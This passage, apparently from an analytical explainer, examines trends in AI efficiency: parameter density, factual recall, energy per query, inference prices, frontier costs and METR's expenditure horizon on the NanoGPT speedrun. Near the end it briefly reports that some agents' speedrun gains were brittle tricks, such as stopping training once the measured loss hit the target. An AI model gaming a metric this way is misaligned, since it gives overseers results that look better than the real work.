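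For example, MiniCPM-2.4B, from February 2024, performed about as well as Mistral-7B, from September 2023. If a reference model would need 9 billion parameters to match either of them, Mistral's density is 9 ÷ 7, or 1.3, and MiniCPM's is 9 ÷ 2.4, or 3.8. MiniCPM's density is 2.9 times Mistral's whatever the effective size, because both models have the same one. Density therefore nearly tripled in about four months.

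Across 29 open-weight base models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled every 3.3 months, or about 12-fold a year. A later estimate puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, or growth of about 11-fold a year. Xiao and colleagues call this trend the Densing Law. They also report that the growth rate rose by 50% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

Tsinghua University, where much of the team works, attributes the rise in density to better model designs, training algorithms and data processing. But density can also rise with no improvement in methods, because the reference models are trained on one trillion tokens and developers can train a small model on many more. On the scaling curve that Qin and colleagues fitted, training a 2.4-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens instead of one trillion makes it as good as a reference model 1.7 times its size. Its density rises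 to 1.7, but training it takes about six times as much compute as training the larger model on one trillion tokens. A developer may accept the extra training compute because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

The fast doubling time therefore does not measure growth in software efficiency. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it also depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. It depends, too, on extrapolation from reference models much smaller than most of the models they rated.

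### Factual recall per parameter

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested whether the same trend holds for stored facts. Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Many ask for the founding year of a little-known institution, and others ask for the field and a piece of work of a particular computer scientist. For 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li fitted

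score = constant + b × log10(parameters) + c × months

The fitted b was 0.149, so a tenfold increase in size added about 15 percentage points to the score. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, the score at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. It rose by 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is indistinguishable from no change.

A slow improvement in density remains possible. The central estimate is a doubling every three years, and the top of the interval is a doubling about every 14 months.

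Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis for *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found serious problems in an earlier version of it, including 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting the problems they could fix lowered the size estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, so the method's estimates for closed models deserve little trust. But the flat trend held in every check, including separate baselines for each developer and different scoring rules. Li has since revised the scoring and removed 89 doubtful questions.

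Li describes the result as a falsification of the Densing Law. Benjamin and Lawrence reply that the law was never meant to cover recall of obscure facts, so the result limits its scope rather than refuting it. That is the better reading, since Li's own figures show rapid gains per parameter on other tests:

| Test | Main demand | Open-weight models | Gain at fixed size, points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
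| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual answers | 10 | 0.03 |

The ten models tested on SimpleQA would be weak evidence alone, but they agree with Li's much larger sample.

### Why reasoning and recall diverge

A model that learns a general procedure can apply it to any number of problems, so better training can fit more problem-solving ability into the same number of parameters. But each arbitrary fact needs its own storage, because the model can't infer it from anything else it knows. For example, storing a founding year takes about 9 bits if 500 years are equally plausible.

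In experiments cited by Li, language models could store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, a billion parameters could hold about 220 million such years. A parameter that takes up 8 bits of memory can't store more than 8 bits of knowledge, so if a model with parameters of that size already stores 2 bits in each, it has room for only two more doublings. At the pace of the Densing Law, those doublings would take seven months.

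This limit explains why recall can't keep doubling every few months, but not necessarily why it has been flat. Models may not have reached the limit, and developers may have chosen to train them on mathematics and code instead of obscure facts. Newer models also refuse to answer more often, and Li counts a refusal as a failure to recall. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of one difficult set of Li's questions, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Refusals probably don't explain the flat trend among open-weight models, because it was also flat when the scoring penalized wrong answers but not refusals.

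Even the number of parameters is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, its density is 16 times as high when only the active ones are counted. The total is the better denominator for factual recall. Benjamin and Lawrence found that such a model recalls facts roughly as well as an ordinary model with 600 billion parameters, although it needs far less computation per token.

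## Progress per unit of energy

The number of parameters a model uses per token largely determines how many operations an answer takes, and the hardware determines how much electricity those operations need. People often confuse three quantities: the operations hardware performs per joule, the energy per answer at a given quality, and the total energy AI uses. Operations per joule rise by about 40% a year. The energy needed for a simple text answer has recently fallen tenfold or more a year. Total energy use is still rising because developers train larger models and people use AI more and for longer tasks.

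### Operations per joule

A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a chip's speed (FLOP per second) by its power in watts gives its operations per joule. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), this figure has doubled every two years for leading AI chips. Nvidia's H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, and Meta's MTIA up to 2.1 × 10^12. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated a doubling every three years, or 26% a year. The two estimates cover different sets of chips, so they don't establish that hardware progress has sped up.

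More recent data on the largest data centres suggest that the 40% rate still holds. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.4-fold annual growth in computing capacity per watt. This is only a rough check, because the site with the most computing capacity isn't always the one with the most power.

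The chip ratings assume full speed, but a working data centre does much less computation per joule. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier training runs at around 10^26 FLOP. At the H100's rated efficiency, such a run would use about 20 gigawatt-hours (GWh). If the chips reached only 40% of their peak speed while drawing full power, it would use 50 GWh. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs account for about 40% of the power in AI data centres, with much of the rest going to cooling and other equipment. Including that overhead would bring the total to about 125 GWh.

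Operations per joule would keep rising even if nobody improved a model, so the figure can't measure progress in capability. It does affect the energy needed to train a model of fixed capability, which falls by a factor equal to the hardware gain times the software efficiency gain. If software efficiency grows 3- to 10-fold a year, that energy falls 4.2- to 14-fold a year, and hardware contributes at most about a quarter of the fall on a logarithmic scale.

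### Intelligence per watt

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tried to measure models and hardware together. They used two main ratios:

accuracy per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power

accuracy per joule = average accuracy ÷ average energy per query

The study tested more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss, on eight kinds of chip. It used roughly one million queries, half of them real ChatGPT prompts and half reasoning questions, and about 40,000 more questions from MMLU-Pro and a graduate-level test. An answer to a chat prompt counted as correct if another model judged it at least as good as the answer from the much larger Qwen3-235B. The study tracked progress by pairing each year's best small model with a leading chip.

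| Year | Model | Chip | Correct answers | Accuracy per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, or 2.3-fold a year. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and a factor of 1.7 to better hardware. The first factor is the rise in accuracy (71.3 ÷ 23.2), and the second is the fall in average power.

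Accuracy per watt does not account for how long an answer takes. Two equally accurate machines that each draw 200 watts get the same score, even if one takes twice as long and so uses twice the energy. Accuracy per joule includes this difference. It rose 18-fold over a period the paper gives as 16 months, with models contributing a factor of 3.1 and hardware a factor of 5.9.

Hardware contributes more to this second ratio because newer chips also finish sooner. But a model that performs fewer operations per token also finishes sooner, and the split seems to count that saving as a hardware gain, so the overall gain is more reliable than the split.

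Neither ratio holds quality fixed, since the newer models answered far more of the queries. Accuracy also can't exceed 100%, so the models' factor can grow at most another 1.4-fold on these queries, from 71.3%.

The figures also depend on how the models are run. Saad-Falcon and colleagues processed one query at a time for the yearly comparison. When they processed 64 at once on a cloud chip, accuracy per joule was 11 to 20 times as high. In a simulation, they sent queries to small models where possible and to Qwen3-235B otherwise. Choosing the right model for 80% of queries used 64% less energy than sending them all to Qwen3-235B, without any new model or chip.

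All these results come from single questions and answers. The 2026 revision of the study also includes agent tasks with many steps, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues report the same general patterns for them.

### Google's median prompt

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured energy use on the machines that run Google's Gemini assistant. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. Of this, the AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the ordinary processors and memory beside them 0.06 Wh, idle machines kept ready for use 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead 0.02 Wh. Counting only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient data centres, would have given 0.10 Wh. The 0.24 Wh figure excludes training, outside networks and users' own devices.

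Other estimates are similar. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, estimates that the median query to an efficiently run frontier model uses 0.31 Wh, and that half of queries use between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Ostrovsky estimates 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

Google's figure fell 33-fold in a year, which implies it was about 8 Wh in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to model improvements and 1.4 to keeping the machines busier. The model improvements include distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and lower-precision calculations.

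However, the median prompt isn't a fixed task, because people may ask different questions from one year to the next, and the answers may change in length and quality. The reported median is also an average for one model. Elsworth and colleagues rank the models by average energy per prompt, then report the average for the model that handles the middle prompt.

The result can therefore jump when prompts move from one model to another. Suppose a company runs a large model that uses 5 Wh per prompt and a small one that uses 0.2 Wh:

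| | Year 0 | Year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts handled by the large model | 55% | 45% |
| Share handled by the small model | 45% | 55% |
| Median energy per prompt | 5 Wh | 0.2 Wh |
| Mean energy per prompt | 2.84 Wh | 2.36 Wh |

The median falls 25-fold and the mean only 17%, although neither model has changed. There is no evidence that Google's figure fell mainly for this reason, but a company that introduces small models for everyday questions will see some of this effect.

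Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, which would make the mean unrepresentative of a typical user. The median suits that purpose, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would not give Google's total energy use for those prompts. The 33-fold fall also doesn't measure efficiency at fixed quality. If the 2025 answers were much better, the gain at fixed quality could be larger.

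### Long reasoning and agent runs

Median energy per prompt doesn't reflect the most energy-intensive prompts, which are increasingly important. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but that generating video, reasoning at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

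An article excerpted by skybrian gives the IEA's 2026 estimates for agents as around 1.1 Wh for a standard request and 50 Wh for one with reasoning. The second figure is more than 200 times Google's median, even though it counts only the electricity used by GPUs. The Microsoft study estimates that long reasoning and agent queries increase energy use more than tenfold, because they generate more tokens and the hardware can process fewer such queries at the same time.

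Energy per request can therefore rise because models have become more capable. An agent that uses 50 Wh to fix a program does work that a 0.24 Wh chat answer could not, so comparing the two reveals little about efficiency. Measuring efficiency would require finding how much energy an older system needed to make the same repair, if it could make it at all.

### Power for training

Training energy is harder to express per task, so analysts usually track the power a run draws. Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. If training compute grows 4.5× a year, the estimate Redwood Research cites, and hardware efficiency grows 1.4×, the energy per run should grow about 3.2× a year. Energy is power multiplied by time, so doubling the power leaves a factor of 1.6 unexplained. Longer runs, fuller use of each chip's potential speed, or less precise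 arithmetic could account for the difference.

The power used for training shows how much developers are willing and able to commit to their largest models, but a doubling in power could accompany either fast or slow gains in capability. Power use also helps show when physical limits might matter. Ostrovsky writes that training a frontier model could require 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if trends continue, while the largest power plant in the United States generates about 7. Developers could get around that limit by linking several data centres.

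### Why the total rises while each task gets cheaper

A hypothetical example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a company handles a billion simple prompts and a million agent tasks a day. Over the next year, the energy used per task falls tenfold for both kinds, with no change in quality. The number of simple prompts triples, and the number of agent tasks grows a hundredfold because agents have become useful to more people.

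| | Year 0 | Year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per simple prompt | 0.3 Wh | 0.03 Wh |
| Simple prompts per day | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Energy per agent task | 50 Wh | 5 Wh |
| Agent tasks per day | 1 million | 100 million |
| Mean energy per request | 0.35 Wh | 0.19 Wh |
| Total energy per day | 350 MWh | 590 MWh |

In year 1, the simple prompts use 90 megawatt-hours (MWh) and the agent tasks use 500 MWh. Total energy use rises by 69%, even though each type of task now needs a tenth of the energy. The median request also uses a tenth of the energy, but the mean falls by less than half because agent tasks make up a larger share of requests. Only the energy per simple prompt and the energy per agent task measure efficiency at fixed capability. Neither measures how much more capable the best agent has become.

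Actual electricity use is rising too. The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and that consumption by AI-focused data centres grew 50%. Simple questions account for little of this consumption. The IEA calculates that if AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year.

In April 2026, the IEA projected that all data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects about 1,000 TWh, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). In the April projection, AI-focused data centres triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030. That is growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate.

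IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that the agency bases its projections on expected server shipments, which are limited by shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections. The slower growth it projects is therefore not a forecast that AI progress will slow. In one alternative case, demand for AI matches the central projection, but more efficient models and hardware meet it with less electricity. Total consumption thus can't show how much useful work AI does, let alone how capable the best models are.

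### Progress with a fixed supply of power

A limit on power would slow progress without stopping it. In the earlier made-up example, training compute grew 4× a year and software efficiency 3×, and the index gained 10.8 points a year. If the power and length of the largest training run stopped growing, better hardware would still raise its compute 1.4× a year. Effective compute would then grow 4.2× a year (1.4 × 3), and the index would gain 6.2 points a year.

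This measure holds the energy budget fixed. More than three quarters of the remaining gain comes from software, so the result depends mostly on whether software efficiency would still grow 3× a year if compute grew more slowly.

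## The price of a fixed level and the cost of the best

Since 2024, the price of a fixed level of model performance has fallen roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Over much the same period, the cost of running the best model available at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both figures cover running trained models, not training them.

### Building a price curve

Researchers build a price-per-capability curve in three steps:

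1. They choose a benchmark and a score, such as 50% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.
2. For each date, they list the models on sale that reach the score and work out what it costs to run the whole benchmark on each one.
3. They keep the lowest cost at each date and plot it over time on a logarithmic axis.

The cost in the second step is

cost = (input tokens × price per input token) + (output tokens × price per output token)

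where output tokens include any reasoning before the answer. METR (2026) calls the least spending with which a model reaches a chosen score its "expenditure at fixed score".

Many published curves leave out the number of tokens and track only the price per token. A made-up case shows how far this can mislead. Suppose two models get the same score, but the newer one reasons at length:

| | Old model | New model |
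|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Output tokens per answer | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Cost of 1,000 answers | $10 | $16 |

The price per token fell fivefold, but the same performance now costs 60% more.

Token prices can also understate the fall in cost. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold, a rate of about 5× a year, even though the figures imply that each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much.

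Token prices are also not very informative if the models behind them keep changing. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, a fall of only 1.9× and 1.6× a year. But the models in each tier also improved, so the price of a fixed level of performance fell faster than the price of a tier.

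### Epoch AI's range of 9× to 900×

In 2025 Epoch AI took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks and tracked the lowest token price at which a buyer could match each score. The prices fell by between 9× and 900× a year. Three cases from its data cover nearly the whole range:

| Level to match | First price per million tokens | Last price per million tokens | Time between them | Yearly fall of the fitted line |
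|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a coding test | $3.25 | $0.12 | 18 months | about 9× |
| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond | $37.50 | $0.12 | 21 months | 40× |
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond | $7.50 | $0.12 | 7 months | about 900× |

All three records end with the same model, Microsoft's small Phi 4, from December 2024. The price of GPT-4o-level performance fell about 63-fold in seven months, and converting that to a yearly rate assumes the same pace for another five months. The trend line is also fitted to only four models, and without Phi 4, a line through the other three falls about 30-fold a year.

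The range is wide partly because prices fell faster at some performance levels than at others, and partly because short records produce extreme rates, as they do for training compute. Epoch AI noted that the fastest price falls were all recent and might not last.

Epoch AI has since become more cautious about the study, writing in 2026 that it was not ideal evidence because it doesn't account for reasoning models or for tasks where longer answers are valuable. The results are probably also unusually vulnerable to distortion by models that developers tuned to the benchmarks, or whose training data included the questions. A small, cheap model that does well on GPQA Diamond may be a poor substitute for GPT-4o in other work.

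### *The Price of Progress*

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), the most careful public estimate, accounts for token use by combining token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It uses the cheapest provider found for each model and covers the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond.

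They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

ln(cost of the benchmark) = constant + b × logit(score) + c × years

The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. The coefficient c measures how the cost of reaching a given score changes over time. If c is −1.67, for example, the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

The main results cover only models on the price-performance frontier, which means that no earlier model was both cheaper to run and better.

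| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Price points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 53 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | 13 |

A factor below 1 means the price rose, so the programming data are consistent with no progress. The other two intervals are well above 1 and well below Epoch AI's upper figure of 900×. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower rates to counting tokens, starting the record later, and using almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

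Limiting the sample to models on the frontier raises the estimates. With all models included, the yearly falls are 3.8×, 7.0× and 1.6×. Gundlach and colleagues note that developers also design models for speed or for other tasks, so a model off this frontier may still be an advance. Their point is reasonable, but limiting the sample also keeps models that scored well on one benchmark by luck. The higher, frontier-only rates are more relevant to a buyer who always switches to the best deal.

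The measured fall in cost depends even more on the level of performance than on the choice of sample. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. High scores were new and expensive at the start of the period, whereas developers had already spent years making low scores cheap.

Later estimates are similar or higher. In February 2026 Epoch AI estimated the fall in price very roughly at 5× to 10× a year. In September David Roodman and Lynette Bye, writing for Epoch AI, estimated it at 13× year over year. These figures come from separate analyses, so the higher one doesn't establish that prices have begun to fall faster.

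### Why a fixed level gets cheaper

A price can fall because chips improve, because a model needs less computation for the same result, or because the seller accepts a smaller profit. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. They divided the price fall for these models by the fall in hardware costs and treated the result as algorithmic progress. They attributed the difference between the price falls for open-weight models and for the full sample to competition.

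| Source of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Less computation for the same score | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Competition | 1.16× | 2.5× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The hardware factor makes little difference to the result. Epoch AI now estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, and using that figure lowers the algorithmic part only to 3.1×. The choice of models matters much more. Across all open-weight models, not just those on the frontier, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year before any adjustment for hardware. The 3× figure therefore describes the best available models, not the typical one. It also covers only the computation needed to run a model, which can fall at a different rate from the computation needed to train it.

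Several methods reduce that computation. Distilled models are smaller, so each token takes fewer operations. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Other methods shrink the stored intermediate results that a model uses as it generates text, or let it use fewer of them. Developers can also train a model to reason more briefly. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially shorter between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

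Profit margins work differently because a seller can cut them only so far. Suppose answering a set of questions costs a provider $1.00 one year and $0.33 the next, while the price falls from $2.00 to $0.30. Better methods and chips lowered the cost threefold, but the price fell almost sevenfold because the provider went from a $1.00 profit to a $0.03 loss. The extra fall happens once, and the price may rise again when the provider stops subsidising its customers. Gundlach and colleagues removed models with a price of zero, which they took to be promotions, but nobody can detect a partial subsidy from prices alone.

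They did find one probable effect of competition. For GPQA Diamond scores between 40% and 60%, the price dropped suddenly for closed models but not for open-weight ones, which suggests that sellers cut their margins.

Distillation may also have a limit, because Epoch AI expects that below some size a model can't be a good general agent, however it's trained. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so prices based on benchmark scores may overstate how cheap real work has become.

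### Why the best gets more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues also calculated the cost of running each record-setting model on the three benchmarks. That cost rose 3× to 18× a year, depending on the benchmark. These rates are rough because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark, but the cost clearly rose on all three.

Larger models and longer reasoning have raised the cost of each new record faster than cheaper inference has lowered it. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

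The two rates together determine how fast progress is for someone whose budget doesn't grow. Suppose that the best score rises steadily, that the cost of getting it grows by a factor of g a year, and that any given score then gets cheaper by a factor of p a year. A buyer with a fixed budget advances at this fraction of the frontier's pace:

ln p ÷ (ln p + ln g)

The buyer moves at 68% of the frontier's pace with p = 10 and g = 3, and at 36% with p = 5 and g = 18. In both cases, the buyer gets better AI each year but falls further behind the frontier.

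Direct measurements differ between tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among models on the price-performance frontier, GPQA Diamond scores rose by 1.30 logits a year overall and by 0.68 at a fixed cost. At those rates, a score of 50% would rise to 79% and 66%, respectively, after a year. About half of the progress on this test was therefore associated with higher spending per answer.

Spending mattered less on the mathematics and programming tests. Holding cost fixed lowered the yearly gain from 2.60 to 2.20 logits in mathematics and from 1.10 to 0.89 in programming. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved both skills without directly raising the cost of each answer. The GPQA Diamond result also depends on the sample. Among the seven record-setting models alone, adjusting for cost did not change the trend, but seven models are too few to separate the effects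 of cost and date.

### Ord's case that spending bought the recent gains

In three essays from late 2025, Toby Ord argued that developers had achieved much of their recent progress by rapidly increasing computation, and that they couldn't keep doing so. His *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model, with the model it was probably built on, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

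Ord plotted the reasoning model's score against the logarithm of the tokens it used. The older model's score was a little below the resulting line. That gap is how much reinforcement learning improved the score at an equal number of tokens, and the rest of the improvement came from reasoning for longer.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
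|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The distinction matters because users pay for longer reasoning with every answer. On the hardest MATH problems, the model used up to 30 times as many tokens, so an answer cost up to 30 times as much.

But the shares don't measure how much reinforcement learning contributed. The older model had not learned to use such long reasoning well, so without the training the second gain would not have been available at any price. Ord agrees that the training made that gain possible. The table is better evidence about who pays for the improvement than about what caused it, and it covers only one pair of models.

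Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, then asked what developers would gain by expanding reinforcement learning itself. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two graphs of its score on AIME problems. Using 100 times as much computation for reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is half as steep, so matching a given gain takes twice as many tenfold increases:

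multiple of reinforcement learning = (multiple of inference)²

A 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning would therefore bring the same gain as a 100-fold increase in reasoning. OpenAI's graph for o3 fits this rule, rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases.

Such poor returns were acceptable while reinforcement learning was a small part of total training computation. Once it uses as much computation as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. xAI indicated in July 2025 that Grok 4 had reached this point. Ord estimated that the industry had already expanded reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the cost of training. By Ord's rough conversion, matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take another million-fold increase, which Ord considered infeasible.

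Epoch AI accepts that longer reasoning is often a cheaper way to solve a problem than more reinforcement learning, but doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 graphs, and the slopes come from only a few points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one published comparison, a better algorithm more than doubled the slope, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Reinforcement learning was such a small expense that OpenAI had little reason to economise on it, so later models probably get more from it.

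This reply weakens the forecast more than it weakens the account of the past. If methods improve, the next tenfold increase can bring more progress than the last one did, but it will still cost far more than a tenfold increase did in 2024.

Ord's assumption that pretraining had stalled has also held up poorly, because OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen much faster than before. A stall would have left longer reasoning as the main use for additional computation. The steady rise of the best ECI score up to June 2026 is weaker evidence against Ord, because he has said that the slowdown should become noticeable from 2027.

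### What an agent costs per hour of human work

Time horizons are normally reported without costs. METR measures the best performance it can get from a model and spends freely to get it. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* proposes dividing the cost of a task at a model's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon. The result is the model's cost per hour of work, counted in the hours a human would take, which can be compared with a wage.

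If the horizon and the cost of a task both triple, the hourly rate stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, each new frontier model is less competitive with people at its longest tasks, even though it can do more.

Ord read the rates from a METR graph of how each model's time horizon grows with its budget. On this graph, people cost about $120 an hour at any task length. A model's hourly rate is lowest at some intermediate length, then climbs as extra spending brings smaller gains. Grok 4's lowest rate was $0.40 an hour, and o3's was $40. Near the longest tasks they could manage, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour, GPT-5 about $120 and o3 about $350. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates.

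Ord calls this moderate evidence and lists several weaknesses. The graph has few models, and METR estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of o1, which may have made them look several times more expensive than they were. Those two models account for much of the apparent trend.

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's data found a more basic problem with the method. The graph's horizontal axis shows the most a model may spend on any task, not what it spends on a task as long as its horizon. A model needs a high limit to complete a few very long, expensive tasks, and success on those raises its estimated horizon. Dividing the limit by the horizon therefore divides the cost of a long task by the length of a much shorter one. GPT-5, for example, needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its median successful attempt at tasks of that length cost $1.29.

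The reanalysis instead compared the cost of tokens with the cost of human labour on tasks that each model completed and that were close to its own horizon in length. For current frontier models, the token cost was about 3% of the human cost, and this ratio had not risen as horizons grew. Limiting spending to 1/32 of the human cost hardly changed the growth trend. Horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024 under every limit tested.

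This is the better comparison for an employer, who wants to know the cost of a given piece of work. It is also biased, since a model may succeed mainly on tasks that are easy and cheap for it. Including failed attempts raised the costs of o1 and o3 noticeably but left most other models' costs about the same. The token prices are also approximate, because the data don't separate input from output tokens.

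When the ratio is 3%, usable work costs more than 3% of the human price, because half the attempts at the 50% horizon fail and a person has to find out which. Suppose that each attempt costs 3% of the human price, that checking it takes a tenth of the time a person needs to do the task, and that each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success. An employer then needs two attempts on average, so a success costs 2 × (3% + 10%), or 26% of the human price. Because most of that is checking, another tenfold fall in the price of inference would lower the total only to about 21%, and a more reliable model would save more.

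Epoch AI separately objects that Ord's comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out, and that their abilities get cheaper afterwards. In its example, an AI system first becomes able to copy a complex web application at a cost of $50,000. If the price falls 10× a year, the same job costs $500 two years later. At 5× a year, it would cost $2,000. If prices fall this fast, high costs at the frontier would delay the wide use of a new ability by a year or two, but wouldn't prevent it.

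### METR's expenditure horizon

Many research problems have no pass mark, because researchers can always improve the result. For such problems, METR proposed a measure in July 2026 called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss in the least time on eight H100 chips. Contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. The work resembles part of what AI companies do, and it produced the Muon optimiser, which is now widely used.

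To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements. These took about 140 hours and reduced the training time by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the hours for all the contributions. After METR corrected these estimates against the interviews, they came to about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

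Six models then worked alone for up to five days, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and computing time. METR reran the agents' solutions many times, because a lucky measurement can look like an improvement.

OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to have achieved nothing. The other four models had expenditure horizons from $600 to $3,300, the longest being Claude Opus 4.8's. People pay $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so that horizon corresponds to an improvement of about 1.3%.

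These sums are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates has gone into the contest. Of the verified improvements, the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of the gain from Claude Opus 4.8 and 50% of the gain from GPT-5.5. Others were too brittle, such as stopping training as soon as the measured loss reached the target.

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

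| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in that assumption changes Claude Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, because the agent's progress slows sharply and the two curves cross at a shallow angle. The ranking of models is fairly stable, but the dollar figures are not very reliable. METR also left out people's computing costs, which the two contributors estimate at $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of what most agents spent, probably because METR gave them constant access to 32 chips. A more economical setup would cost less, though METR doubts it would change the horizons dramatically.

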